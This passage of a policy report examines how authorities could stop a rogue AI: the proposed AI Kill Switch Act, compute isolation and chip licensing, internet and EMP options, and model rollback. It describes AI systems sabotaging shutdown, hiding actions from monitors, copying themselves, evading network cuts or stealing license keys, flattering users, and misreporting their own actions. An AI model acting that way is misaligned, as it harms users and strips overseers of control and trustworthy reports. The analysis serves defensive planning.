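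The law would also delay a shutdown. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules governing the US grid have no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility over what its computers are doing to people far away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the agent could have copied itself by then. Congress could fix the legal problem by creating an emergency power, but the facility would still have its generators.

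### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most developed U.S. proposal for such a power is aimed at developers rather than electricity companies. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach.

The bill would apply to a company that meets two main tests. The company must operate an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, at US cloud prices, and it must have earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year while offering it to others. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year, so coverage could change.

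A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing outputs
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down altogether

When writing the detailed rules, DHS would have to consider requiring milder measures too, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

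Under the bill, companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The term includes sabotage of a shutdown instruction, an AI concealing its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also includes loss of control, which the bill defines broadly enough to cover a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count.

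Once DHS determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could order the company to take any of the four actions above, or a milder one, in proportion to the danger. DHS would first consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and records for investigators, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which DHS would then verify. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours and could take the case to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

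At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it doesn't, he and Moran would have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be in a stronger position in January, though, when he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority in the House.

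The bill might not have covered the breach that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. DHS could argue that the test stopped being controlled when the agents entered another company's servers. The model's unreleased status is harder to address, because a model with no customers earns no revenue and so doesn't meet the bill's revenue requirement. DHS could try to close this gap when it updates the definitions, but the most capable models may spend months in internal use before release, so it would be safer for Congress to close it in the bill.

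Colgan and colleagues' leased-hardware example is harder for the Lieu–Moran bill to handle. The mid-sized firm would probably earn too little to be covered. The developer might be covered, but its license gives it no control over the fine-tuned agent, and a DHS order wouldn't create any. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. This is a little unfair to the bill where developers run their own models, because it requires them to have a working switch, but the criticism is accurate in other cases.

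### Who decides, what goes off, and on what evidence

The sponsors argue that someone should be able to stop a dangerous model and that the government's authority to order a shutdown should be clear in advance. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Lieu as warning that powerful AI systems can "go rogue" or resist human intervention. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that no existing law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

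In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who activates the switch, what it shuts off, and when using it is justified. The government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 raised all three problems.

The decision came from the Commerce Department, which probably relied on its power to control exports. Rozenshtein explains that the department can impose a license requirement immediately by sending a company a letter, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls this power the "fastest and least answerable instrument"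 the administration had.

The order also cut off Americans' access, although it named only foreign nationals. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an "export" under the existing rules, which have not traditionally applied to foreign customers of American online software.

The two sides disagreed about the evidence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon usable. Anthropic said the method had found only a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. CEPA objected that the government had reviewed and cleared the model before launch, then had it disabled within 24 hours of a company's complaint. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic restored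 both models.

Maldonado (2026) makes the case for legislation in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, and Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that the process is fair and has a sound technical basis. So the June order may be a better argument for a law like the Lieu–Moran bill than against one, because without a new law, officials may still use the shutdown power they have already found in export law.

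The bill settles who decides and offers measures milder than a full shutdown. But it doesn't specify how strong the proof must be for DHS to "determine" that an incident has occurred, and the same department would hear the first appeal. The list of incidents is so broad that an agent that concealed one trivial action from a monitor would technically qualify, leaving only the proportionality requirement to prevent an overreaction. Yet DHS could not issue an emergency order until an incident had occurred, even if a model had given clear warning signs, and by then it might be too late. A better version would probably require more evidence for a lasting shutdown than for a pause of a day or two.

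Another objection is that attackers could gain control of a mandatory off switch. A commentary in CyberScoop compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, a device the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access. The next year, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit the same access. The commentary concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Under the Lieu–Moran bill, DHS would send its order to the company rather than hold a switch itself, and developers can already turn off models on their own servers. A badly protected switch could still let an attacker take down a service that millions of people use, so companies would need to guard it about as carefully as they guard the weights.

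### Comparable powers in the EU, the UK and China

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine developers that don't comply. This is the closest in purpose to the American bill, but it resembles a product recall more than an emergency stop, and the Commission may hold talks with the developer first. Parliament didn't write the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 with AI in mind, but UK ministers could use it to make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security. China's 2023 rules on generative AI allow regulators to order a provider to suspend its service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it.

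These powers work best against an identifiable company within the government's own territory, and would do much less against an agent on rented machines abroad. A shutdown in one country can also affect people in others, as the June order did when European customers lost access to Anthropic's models. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* argues that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at them. Even so, their loss of access gives other governments a reason to want some say in how the United States would use such a power.

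### A developer that does not want to lose the revenue

Suppose a developer sees signs that its best-selling model is misaligned. Shutting the model down would cost the developer a lot of money and might send its customers to a competitor. The signs are ambiguous, as they usually are at first, so the developer can always justify delaying the shutdown for another week to investigate.

The June dispute shows how hard it would be to judge such a company's motives. Sacks says the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic says the problem was too small to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. A greedy company or an honest one could have given that answer. But Anthropic complied within hours of receiving a legal order, even though it disagreed.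 This is some evidence that a law-abiding developer will obey an order after refusing a request.

OpenAI is a partial counterexample, because it stopped work voluntarily. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) covers a pause in training after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold for longer, at what it calls significant cost. But the pause only affected the development of future models. OpenAI says the breach did not affect the availability of its products, so the company never had to choose between safety and its current sales. The company had also just been embarrassed very publicly, and a developer with a private suspicion would feel much less pressure to stop.

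Fines would deter some companies more than others. The maximum penalty for defying an order is $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, which would ruin a company near the bill's $500 million revenue threshold. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from the model could lose more in sales by obeying than it would pay in fines. DHS would also have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a fine. The largest developers probably have more to fear from damage to their reputation and from the bill's other remedy, in which the Attorney General asks a court to intervene. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the bill would still rely on profit-driven companies to cooperate.

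Delay seems more likely than outright defiance. DHS would depend partly on the developer for the information it needed to declare an incident, and the developer would have up to 15 days to report one. An agent would need much less time to copy itself. Outside evaluators with direct access to the developer's monitoring could shorten the delay, because the first report would no longer have to come from the developer, which has the most to lose.

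### A model that hospitals depend on

In this case the developer is willing to shut the system down, but doing so could hurt people. Suppose that several hundred hospitals use one model to help read scans and assign beds, and the developer discovers that the model has been hiding some of its actions. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks, so such situations are likely to become more common.

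One compromise is to cut off everyone except the hospitals. This would greatly reduce the number of copies running and might be right for a few hours. But it would leave a suspect model running where its mistakes could be fatal, and if the model were trying to avoid shutdown, the hospitals would be the best place for it to remain. A safer compromise is to limit the model to giving advice that a doctor checks. This would work for reading scans, but not for a hospital bed system that needed the model to make hundreds of changes an hour.

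The hospitals could also switch to another model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its older models were still available, and a customer with adaptable software could have moved to one of them. But an older model from the same developer might share the flaw, and a hospital would need to have tested any replacement beforehand because it can't do so safely during an emergency. The hospital also couldn't count on much warning, because the Lieu–Moran bill requires companies to notify users of an order only "to the extent practicable" and sets no minimum notice period.

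Closing the data center would be worse, because it would also cut off customers who had never used the suspect model. Hospitals, for example, might lose access to their records. This is a strong reason to prefer a model-level shutdown wherever the developer still has control.

A developer worried about its revenue could also claim that patients at the hospitals would die if it turned the model off. It might believe this or be using it as an excuse, and a regulator would have little time to work out which. DHS could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep a list of customers whose work is critical, with a tested fallback for each. The regulator could then check the claim against the list and turn off the model at once for everyone whose fallback was ready.

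## Compute isolation: cutting off chips and networks

Compute isolation means denying an AI system the chips or network connections it needs. Shutdown stops a system from running, whereas an isolated system may survive as a file on a disk or even keep running on a machine with no outside connection, but it can't act on the world or copy itself anywhere new. OpenAI isolated its agents after the Hugging Face breach, three days before staff reported that they had shut everything down.

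Disconnecting a server from the network is often a better first step than cutting its power. Engineers can leave the server switched on, which preserves the contents of its memory for investigators, and they can reconnect it within minutes if the alarm was false. Disconnection also works on servers with backup generators, which would keep them running through a grid cutoff.

How long the isolation has to last depends on what went wrong. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, which arises from the way systems interact or from people's dependence on them, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally undermines the people in charge. If thousands of trading agents start competing for the same funds faster than anyone can follow, breaking the connections between them ends the problem. For accidental cases like this, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers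 that act quickly and reset easily, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. An adversarial system is still there when the network comes back, so he recommends that authorities escalate in deliberate steps and keep the restrictions in place until someone has dealt with the system itself.

### Machines in a known place

Isolation is simplest when responders know which building the system is in, but they still have to choose how much of the building to cut off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the same choice for treaties, where one country needs to check that another has stopped using its AI chips. It points out that an outsider can confirm fairly easily that a whole data center is off, from its power draw or perhaps a thermal image. Unplugging only certain servers spares the other customers, but confirming it may take cameras or a physical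 inspection.

The paper therefore stresses that AI chips should not be housed with other important computing. This would also help in an emergency. If a hospital's records were in a separate building, for example, responders could isolate the AI chips without disrupting the records.

Cutting the network instead of the power requires finding every line out of the building, and a large data center usually has several, from different carriers. This is one reason Colgan and colleagues put forced network disconnection so late in their ladder of responses.

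Cloud accounts are easier to cut off than buildings. Suspending an account immediately cuts off the agent's access to its chips but leaves the weights on disk for investigators to study. This works well if the agent opened the account itself. If the agent has broken into a hospital's account, suspending it cuts off the hospital too. To avoid that, the provider would have to identify which programs belong to the agent.

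### Chips that run only with a license

A machine can be disconnected only if its owner or provider is willing and able to do it. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed building the cutoff into the chips.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes putting a security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centers. The module would check that the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, was valid and up to date. It could also check for an operating license, a digital key specific to that chip that the manufacturer or a regulator would have to renew periodically. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. A regulator could then cut off a chip by not renewing its license.

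*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that an expiring license is the only reliable kind of remote off switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a signal to stop. An AI that had taken over a data center's network could block the signal too. A chip whose license has expired stops without needing a signal.

The chip doesn't need a constant internet connection for this to work. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), it can check the license locally, and the owner can bring in a renewal by hand. An expired license could slow the chip down instead of stopping it.

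*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a variant in which the license allows a fixed amount of computation instead of a fixed period. Once the chip has used up its allowance, the owner has to ask for more. This is a sensible way to limit large training runs, which use chips intensively, but it is less suitable for stopping a rogue AI, because a copy that used its chips lightly could make the allowance last for months.

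If chip licenses lasted 30 days, an agent could keep running for up to a month after the regulator decided to stop it. One-hour licenses would reduce that to an hour at most, but a licensing outage longer than that would stop every licensed chip in the world, including those that hospitals depend on. A regulator might reasonably choose licenses of about a day for ordinary chips and longer ones for a short list of critical users.

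Licensing would be most valuable when nobody knows where the agent is running, because responders then have no operator to call. The regulator could withhold renewal from every chip it couldn't account for, and make each owner show that a machine was clean before its chips could run again. This would disrupt a lot of innocent work, but it would stop copies that investigators had never found.

Someone also has to decide who issues the licenses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes arrangements in which any one of several governments can sign a license, and others in which all of them, or a majority, must sign. In an emergency, a rule that all must sign would let one government stop chips everywhere by refusing. This would be quick, but rival states would be reluctant to accept it. If one signature is enough, a chip stops only when every government refuses. Under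 any of these arrangements, an agent that stole enough of the signing keys could license its own chips.

#### How secure the chips would have to be

CNAS found that much of the necessary technology was already in wide use. Apple uses similar mechanisms to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. But companies don't usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the chips secure enough.

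Making the hardware resist physical tampering is the hardest part. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists this as an open problem because the attackers might include governments. CNAS suggests starting with chips that show permanent signs if someone tampers with them, which would be enough where inspectors could visit occasionally.

This problem is probably less serious for a rogue AI than for the smugglers and hostile governments that CNAS mainly had in mind. An agent running on an honest company's machines can't physically tamper with a chip, so it would have to find a flaw in the firmware or persuade somebody to help. AI agents have become good at finding software flaws, which is a worry, but the CNAS design partly addresses it. If engineers discovered a flaw, the module could block the chip from running until its owner installed the corrected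 firmware. So a version of the chip that was not yet safe to sell to an adversary might still be useful against a runaway agent at home.

### What companies have built since 2024

Nearly three years after the CNAS proposal, the tools closest to wide use can locate chips but not stop them. The most important is Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that Nvidia introduced in 2025. Customers can use it to see where their chips are, monitor their condition, and check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

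On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make its location verification tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but it has not given a start date. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data center chips and that the US Commerce Department uses its records in audits. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that, according to the research group CSET, location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

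One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Signals in a fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can't be more than about 100 kilometers from the server. Developers have demonstrated a delay-based method on Nvidia's H100 chips (Dorsey 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*).

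Locating a chip to within twenty miles is enough to show that a chip meant for Singapore is in Shanghai, but not to identify which of the many data centers in Northern Virginia responders should call. For that they would need a register of who owns each chip and where the owner keeps it. CNAS says licensing would require some way of tracking ownership anyway. A register would also help isolate data centers that might be compromised, which the players wanted to do in the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues describe.

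#### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require chip tracking. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to ensure that advanced AI chips sent abroad have either location tracking or some form of inventory check. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed by December 4, 2026 to attach the act, which was not yet law, to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

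Nvidia appears to disagree privately with its trade association about whether the tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, but the company's decision to impose tracking on foreign neoclouds makes his account more believable.

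This bill is the closest to passing, but it would only help responders find a rogue AI's chips, not turn them off. A supporters' fact sheet, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause responds to an objection from Nvidia, which has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware" in its chips. The compromise may well have been necessary, since tracking is much easier to defend than a power to disable a customer's hardware.

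The timetable is also slow for an emergency. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could also choose periodic inspections instead of electronic tracking, and Rehman objects that a smuggler with advance notice could move the chips before inspectors arrived. For loss of control, the greater drawback is that an inspection every few months gives responders very little information about where chips are today.

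Even a law that required licensing would apply mainly to new chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that chips already in use will keep working for years, so a significant share of the world's computing power would remain outside the licensing system during the transition. Smuggled chips would also be outside it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips are reaching China illegally.

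### Why running a model takes so little hardware

A copy of a leading model needs only a few servers to run, although training the model took tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. During training, the chips have to share their results constantly as the weights change, so developers usually pack them close together and connect them with very fast links. After training, the weights no longer change, so a copy needs only enough memory to hold them and enough processing power for its current task.

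Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, and each copy of the model needs 24 chips to run (three servers with eight chips each). The training cluster could run more than 4,000 copies at once. If authorities cut a rogue AI off from 99.9% of those chips, the remaining 100 could still run four copies.

Isolation is therefore much better at stopping a rogue AI from training a successor than at stopping it from running. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs a huge building and power supply, and the authorities probably know where it is. Three servers could be in almost any commercial data center. An AI running only a few copies would do far less work than one running thousands, so isolation could still greatly reduce the danger without ending it.

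The concentration of the world's AI compute varies across its life cycle, and is high at the manufacturing stage. CNAS notes that a few allied countries contain the supply chain for the most advanced chips, and names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as important partners for the United States. If these governments agreed, they could require a security module in every new leading chip.

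Chips in use are more scattered. Fleet Intelligence covers about 100,000 chips, roughly as many as one company might use for a single large training run. Systems like Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centers, according to Vox. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, partly to stop restricted customers from using them remotely. An export license permits the sale but does not affect how a chip works after it arrives.

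### Shutting down the internet

If an AI has spread to machines around the world and nobody knows which ones, responders might consider cutting the connections between all machines. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examined whether this was possible because, he told Vox, "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes that the AI has spread across the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. It covers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. It considers shutting down the internet, detonating nuclear weapons to create electromagnetic pulses, and using AI tools to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power.

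#### Withdrawing the routes

The internet consists of many separate networks, about 200,000 by Vermeer's count, which belong to phone companies, cloud providers, universities and other organizations. Each network uses a system called the border gateway protocol to send its neighbors a list of the addresses it can reach, and they pass the information on. There is no central map of the routes. If a network withdraws its list, the others no longer have a route through it.

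A small group of companies, known as Tier 1 providers, runs the backbone that connects the internet's other networks. If all of them withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. To do this, the United States would need simultaneous control of almost every Tier 1 provider. There is no published list of them, and Vermeer thinks most are likely to be based abroad. Monitoring systems would also detect the change and might automatically reverse it.

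He considers a shortcut through a newer security system that checks routes against digital certificates. Five regional registries are at the root of that system, so anyone with their keys could make routes appear invalid. Too few networks use it for this to work today. In a 2022 survey of network operators with an interest in routing security, only 15 percent had reviewed or tested an early version.

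Even if the withdrawal succeeded, the cables would remain, and a capable AI might set up its own routes over smaller networks and private links. Vermeer particularly doubts the assumption that it couldn't.

#### Disabling the root servers

The domain name system translates names, such as those of websites, into the numerical addresses that computers use to find one another. Thirteen root servers at the top of this system direct computers to the rest of it. Each root server is a group of machines, and there are nearly 2,000 of these machines around the world.

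Twelve organizations operate the root servers. Nine are headquartered in the United States, and the other three in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore thinks this option may be more practical than withdrawing routes, though getting all 12 to act together would still be extremely difficult.

Vermeer calls the domain name system "a solution to a human problem", and shutting it down could easily hurt the people fighting an AI more than the AI itself. The shutdown would take time to have much effect, because many other servers keep copies of the information they need. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. By then, the AI could have saved the numerical addresses of every machine it used, so it might not notice the loss at all, but the responders' email and websites would stop working.

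#### Disconnecting the cables

Physical disconnection would be harder for an AI to get around. Responders could target internet exchange points, the buildings where networks connect, and the undersea cables that carry more than 99 percent of traffic between continents. There are over 1,000 exchange points, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned as of early 2025.

Vermeer thinks disconnecting all of them is infeasible because it would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly every country would have to agree. But traffic is unevenly distributed, so disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. The extreme example is Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centers handled 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic, according to a 2016 estimate.

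Vermeer concludes that destroying every exchange point would probably slow global traffic but not halt it. Satellites and links within each country would still work, and large technology companies have private fiber networks and undersea cables that bypass the public exchange points.

Slowing traffic could still help, because model weights are large. The trillion-byte file that crosses a fast link in 15 minutes would take more than four and a half days over a satellite connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. That might give responders in the destination country time to find the machine receiving the file.

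Preventing existing copies from coordinating would be much harder. A message with instructions for another copy could be a few thousand bytes and would cross the satellite link in a fraction of a second. So although partial disconnection is a reasonable way to keep an AI from reaching new places, it is poor at stopping existing copies from working together.

All of these measures would do enormous harm. Banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and industrial control systems depend on the internet, and Vermeer expects serious economic and human damage if it goes down without preparation. The measures also wouldn't delete the AI. People would have to find and remove the surviving copies while the internet was off, so they couldn't use it to coordinate the search.

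### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below, but the blast would be too high to flatten buildings. The United States could in theory use such pulses to destroy the electronics that a rogue AI needs, over a wide area and without other countries' help.

The fast first part of the pulse does most of the damage to electronics. Its electric field can peak at 50,000 volts per meter, so a wire one centimeter long could pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components, and longer wires pick up more. Buildings weaken the pulse considerably, though. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field to about a tenth, or 50 volts over the same centimeter. Large data centers may be particularly well shielded, so the pulse might wreck household electronics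 nearby but leave the AI's chips undamaged.

A slower part of the pulse can damage power lines and other parts of the grid. This may be a more promising way to stop the computers, but data centers have their own generators, and the surrounding population would lose electricity first.

Vermeer's estimate of how many weapons it would take depends on how far a strong pulse reaches. To produce the peak field at ground level, a weapon generally has to explode less than 100 kilometers up. The pulse then covers more than a million square kilometers, but it has less than half its peak strength over most of that area. It exceeds 75 percent of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland. A more powerful bomb doesn't help much, because the peak field stops rising above a certain yield.

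The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land. Covering a tenth of it, or 15 million square kilometers, with a strong pulse would therefore take about 150 detonations:

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150

Covering all the land would take about 1,500 detonations. Vermeer estimates between 50 and 100 for the contiguous United States alone. Fewer would be needed if a weaker pulse were enough, but nobody knows whether it would be. The detonations would also have to be spaced out in time, because each one disturbs the part of the atmosphere that produces the pulse, and Vermeer says the necessary delay is unknown. An AI that survived the first detonations could use the delays to move to places the later ones wouldn't reach.

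He sets four conditions for using electromagnetic pulses against a rogue AI:

1. The pulse must do enough damage to the electronics on the ground. There is no practical way to confirm this without setting one off.
2. The United States must have enough weapons of suitable design, and the means to deliver them to the right places.
3. The attack must harm the AI's ability to pursue its aims more than it harms humanity's ability to survive and keep fighting. If the AI had shielded robots or backup copies, the attack could leave people worse off.
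4. The attack must not provoke other countries to retaliate with their own nuclear weapons. Without communication beforehand and some credible sign of what the United States intended, it would look exactly like a nuclear first strike.

Vermeer thinks it very unlikely that all four requirements could be met, especially for a worldwide attack. Avoiding retaliation is the hardest to reconcile with electromagnetic pulse's appeal to planners, which is that one country could use it quickly and alone. To avoid a nuclear war, that country would first have to persuade the other nuclear powers that a rogue AI existed, that the missiles were not aimed at them, and that they should accept the destruction of their own electronics. If they could agree on all that in time, they could probably agree on a less destructive response.

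An electromagnetic pulse weapon also has a targeting problem. If responders knew which data centers the AI was using, they could cut the power to those buildings instead, which Vermeer would prefer. If they didn't know, they would have to cover so much land that the harm to people would be immense. The weapon would make sense only if they knew roughly where the AI was but couldn't disconnect it any other way.

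### Cutting off one country at a time

Vermeer's findings are bleak partly because he examined only what the United States could do alone and at short notice. He says governments that had planned together before the crisis would have other options, including rapid local, regional and national responses. Gruetzemacher's measures for serious incidents include emergency controls on compute and the isolation of national networks.

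Each government has authority over the cable landing stations and exchange points on its own territory, or could pass a law to obtain it. If 30 governments agreed on a signal in advance, they could disconnect their international links simultaneously while keeping their domestic networks running. No country would need to take over a foreign company or fire a missile. Local payment and hospital systems might keep working if they didn't depend on servers abroad, but many now do.

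Such a plan would have serious gaps. Satellite links would have to be handled separately, some governments would refuse to join, and rivals might suspect one another of using the emergency to gain an advantage in AI. Copies of the AI inside each country would keep running, but they would find it harder to spread to new countries, and each government could search its own data centers without waiting for the rest. Many ordinary phone calls now travel over the same networks as the internet, so the governments would need to set up another way to talk to one another beforehand.

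## Rollback and removal: returning to a sound state

Isolation can contain an AI system, but people eventually need their networks and computers back. Before reconnecting, they need models and machines they can trust, and some assurance that no surviving copy of the system will start up again.

"Rollback" can refer to three very different jobs:

- model rollback, in which a developer stops serving a model and serves an earlier one instead
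- system restoration, in which people return the computers, code and records that an AI changed to their earlier state
- weight recall, in which a developer tries to get back weights that have already left its control

OpenAI has rolled back a model in about a day. Restoring a system can take weeks, and no one has found a way to recall published weights.

### Serving an earlier model

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This was a mild case of misalignment. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company thinks this and other changes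 together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. That night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began returning to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

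The rollback was easier because the previous version had been running on the same servers a few days earlier, so OpenAI knew that it worked. The fault was also easy for users to see. Testing before the launch had missed it. Automated test results looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway. If a model hid its faults from users as well, its developer might not know for months that a rollback was needed.

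The nearest comparison from 2026 is Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, though the government's concern was misuse, not misalignment. Customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models for almost three weeks. Access began to return on July 1, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that the company had added a new classifier, a filter that blocks attempts to exploit software flaws. A filter is a reasonable repair when the danger comes from certain requests, but a weaker one for a misaligned model, which might do harm in response to a request that looks innocent.

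In September 2026, OpenAI avoided the need for a rollback by canceling GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. Canceling a model before release is much easier than withdrawing it after customers have come to depend on it.

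Rolling back a model also requires an earlier model that is ready to run. Developers regularly retire old models, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns customers that requests to a retired model fail. In November 2026, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 while it was still rolling out the replacement, GPT-6.2 (Blake 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). A developer may keep a retired model's weights, and Anthropic promised in 2025 to do so for every model it releases publicly, for as long as the company exists. But to bring the model back, the developer would have to find enough chips for it, and customers would have to check that their software still worked with it. Keeping one older model in service as a standby would avoid most of this delay.

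### Restoring what the AI changed

Switching to an earlier model does not undo the changes the withdrawn model has already made to other people's computers. The best evidence on undoing such changes at scale comes from an ordinary software fault.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update made them crash, and many crashed again every time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already reached about 8.5 million machines, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks.

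The fix was to delete a single file. But a computer that crashes while starting up usually can't stay connected long enough to receive a fix. Often someone had to go to the machine, start it in recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some companies had stored their keys on servers that had crashed too. CrowdStrike said 97 percent of its Windows sensors (the copies of its software on customers' machines) were back online after six days, and about 99 percent after ten.

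An AI agent's changes would probably be harder to undo than CrowdStrike's faulty update. Every affected CrowdStrike customer had the same bad file, engineers identified it within hours, and nothing resisted the repair. An agent that spent weeks editing a hospital's software could make a different change on every machine, and investigators might not know when the first one occurred.

Suppose the agent started on March 1 and the hospital found out on March 29. A backup from February 28 would be clean, but it would lack four weeks of test results and prescriptions. The hospital could instead reinstall its programs from the suppliers' original copies, keep the recent records, and compare them with whatever the laboratories and pharmacies had stored separately. This would save the data but take much longer, because people would have to check anything the agent could have altered.

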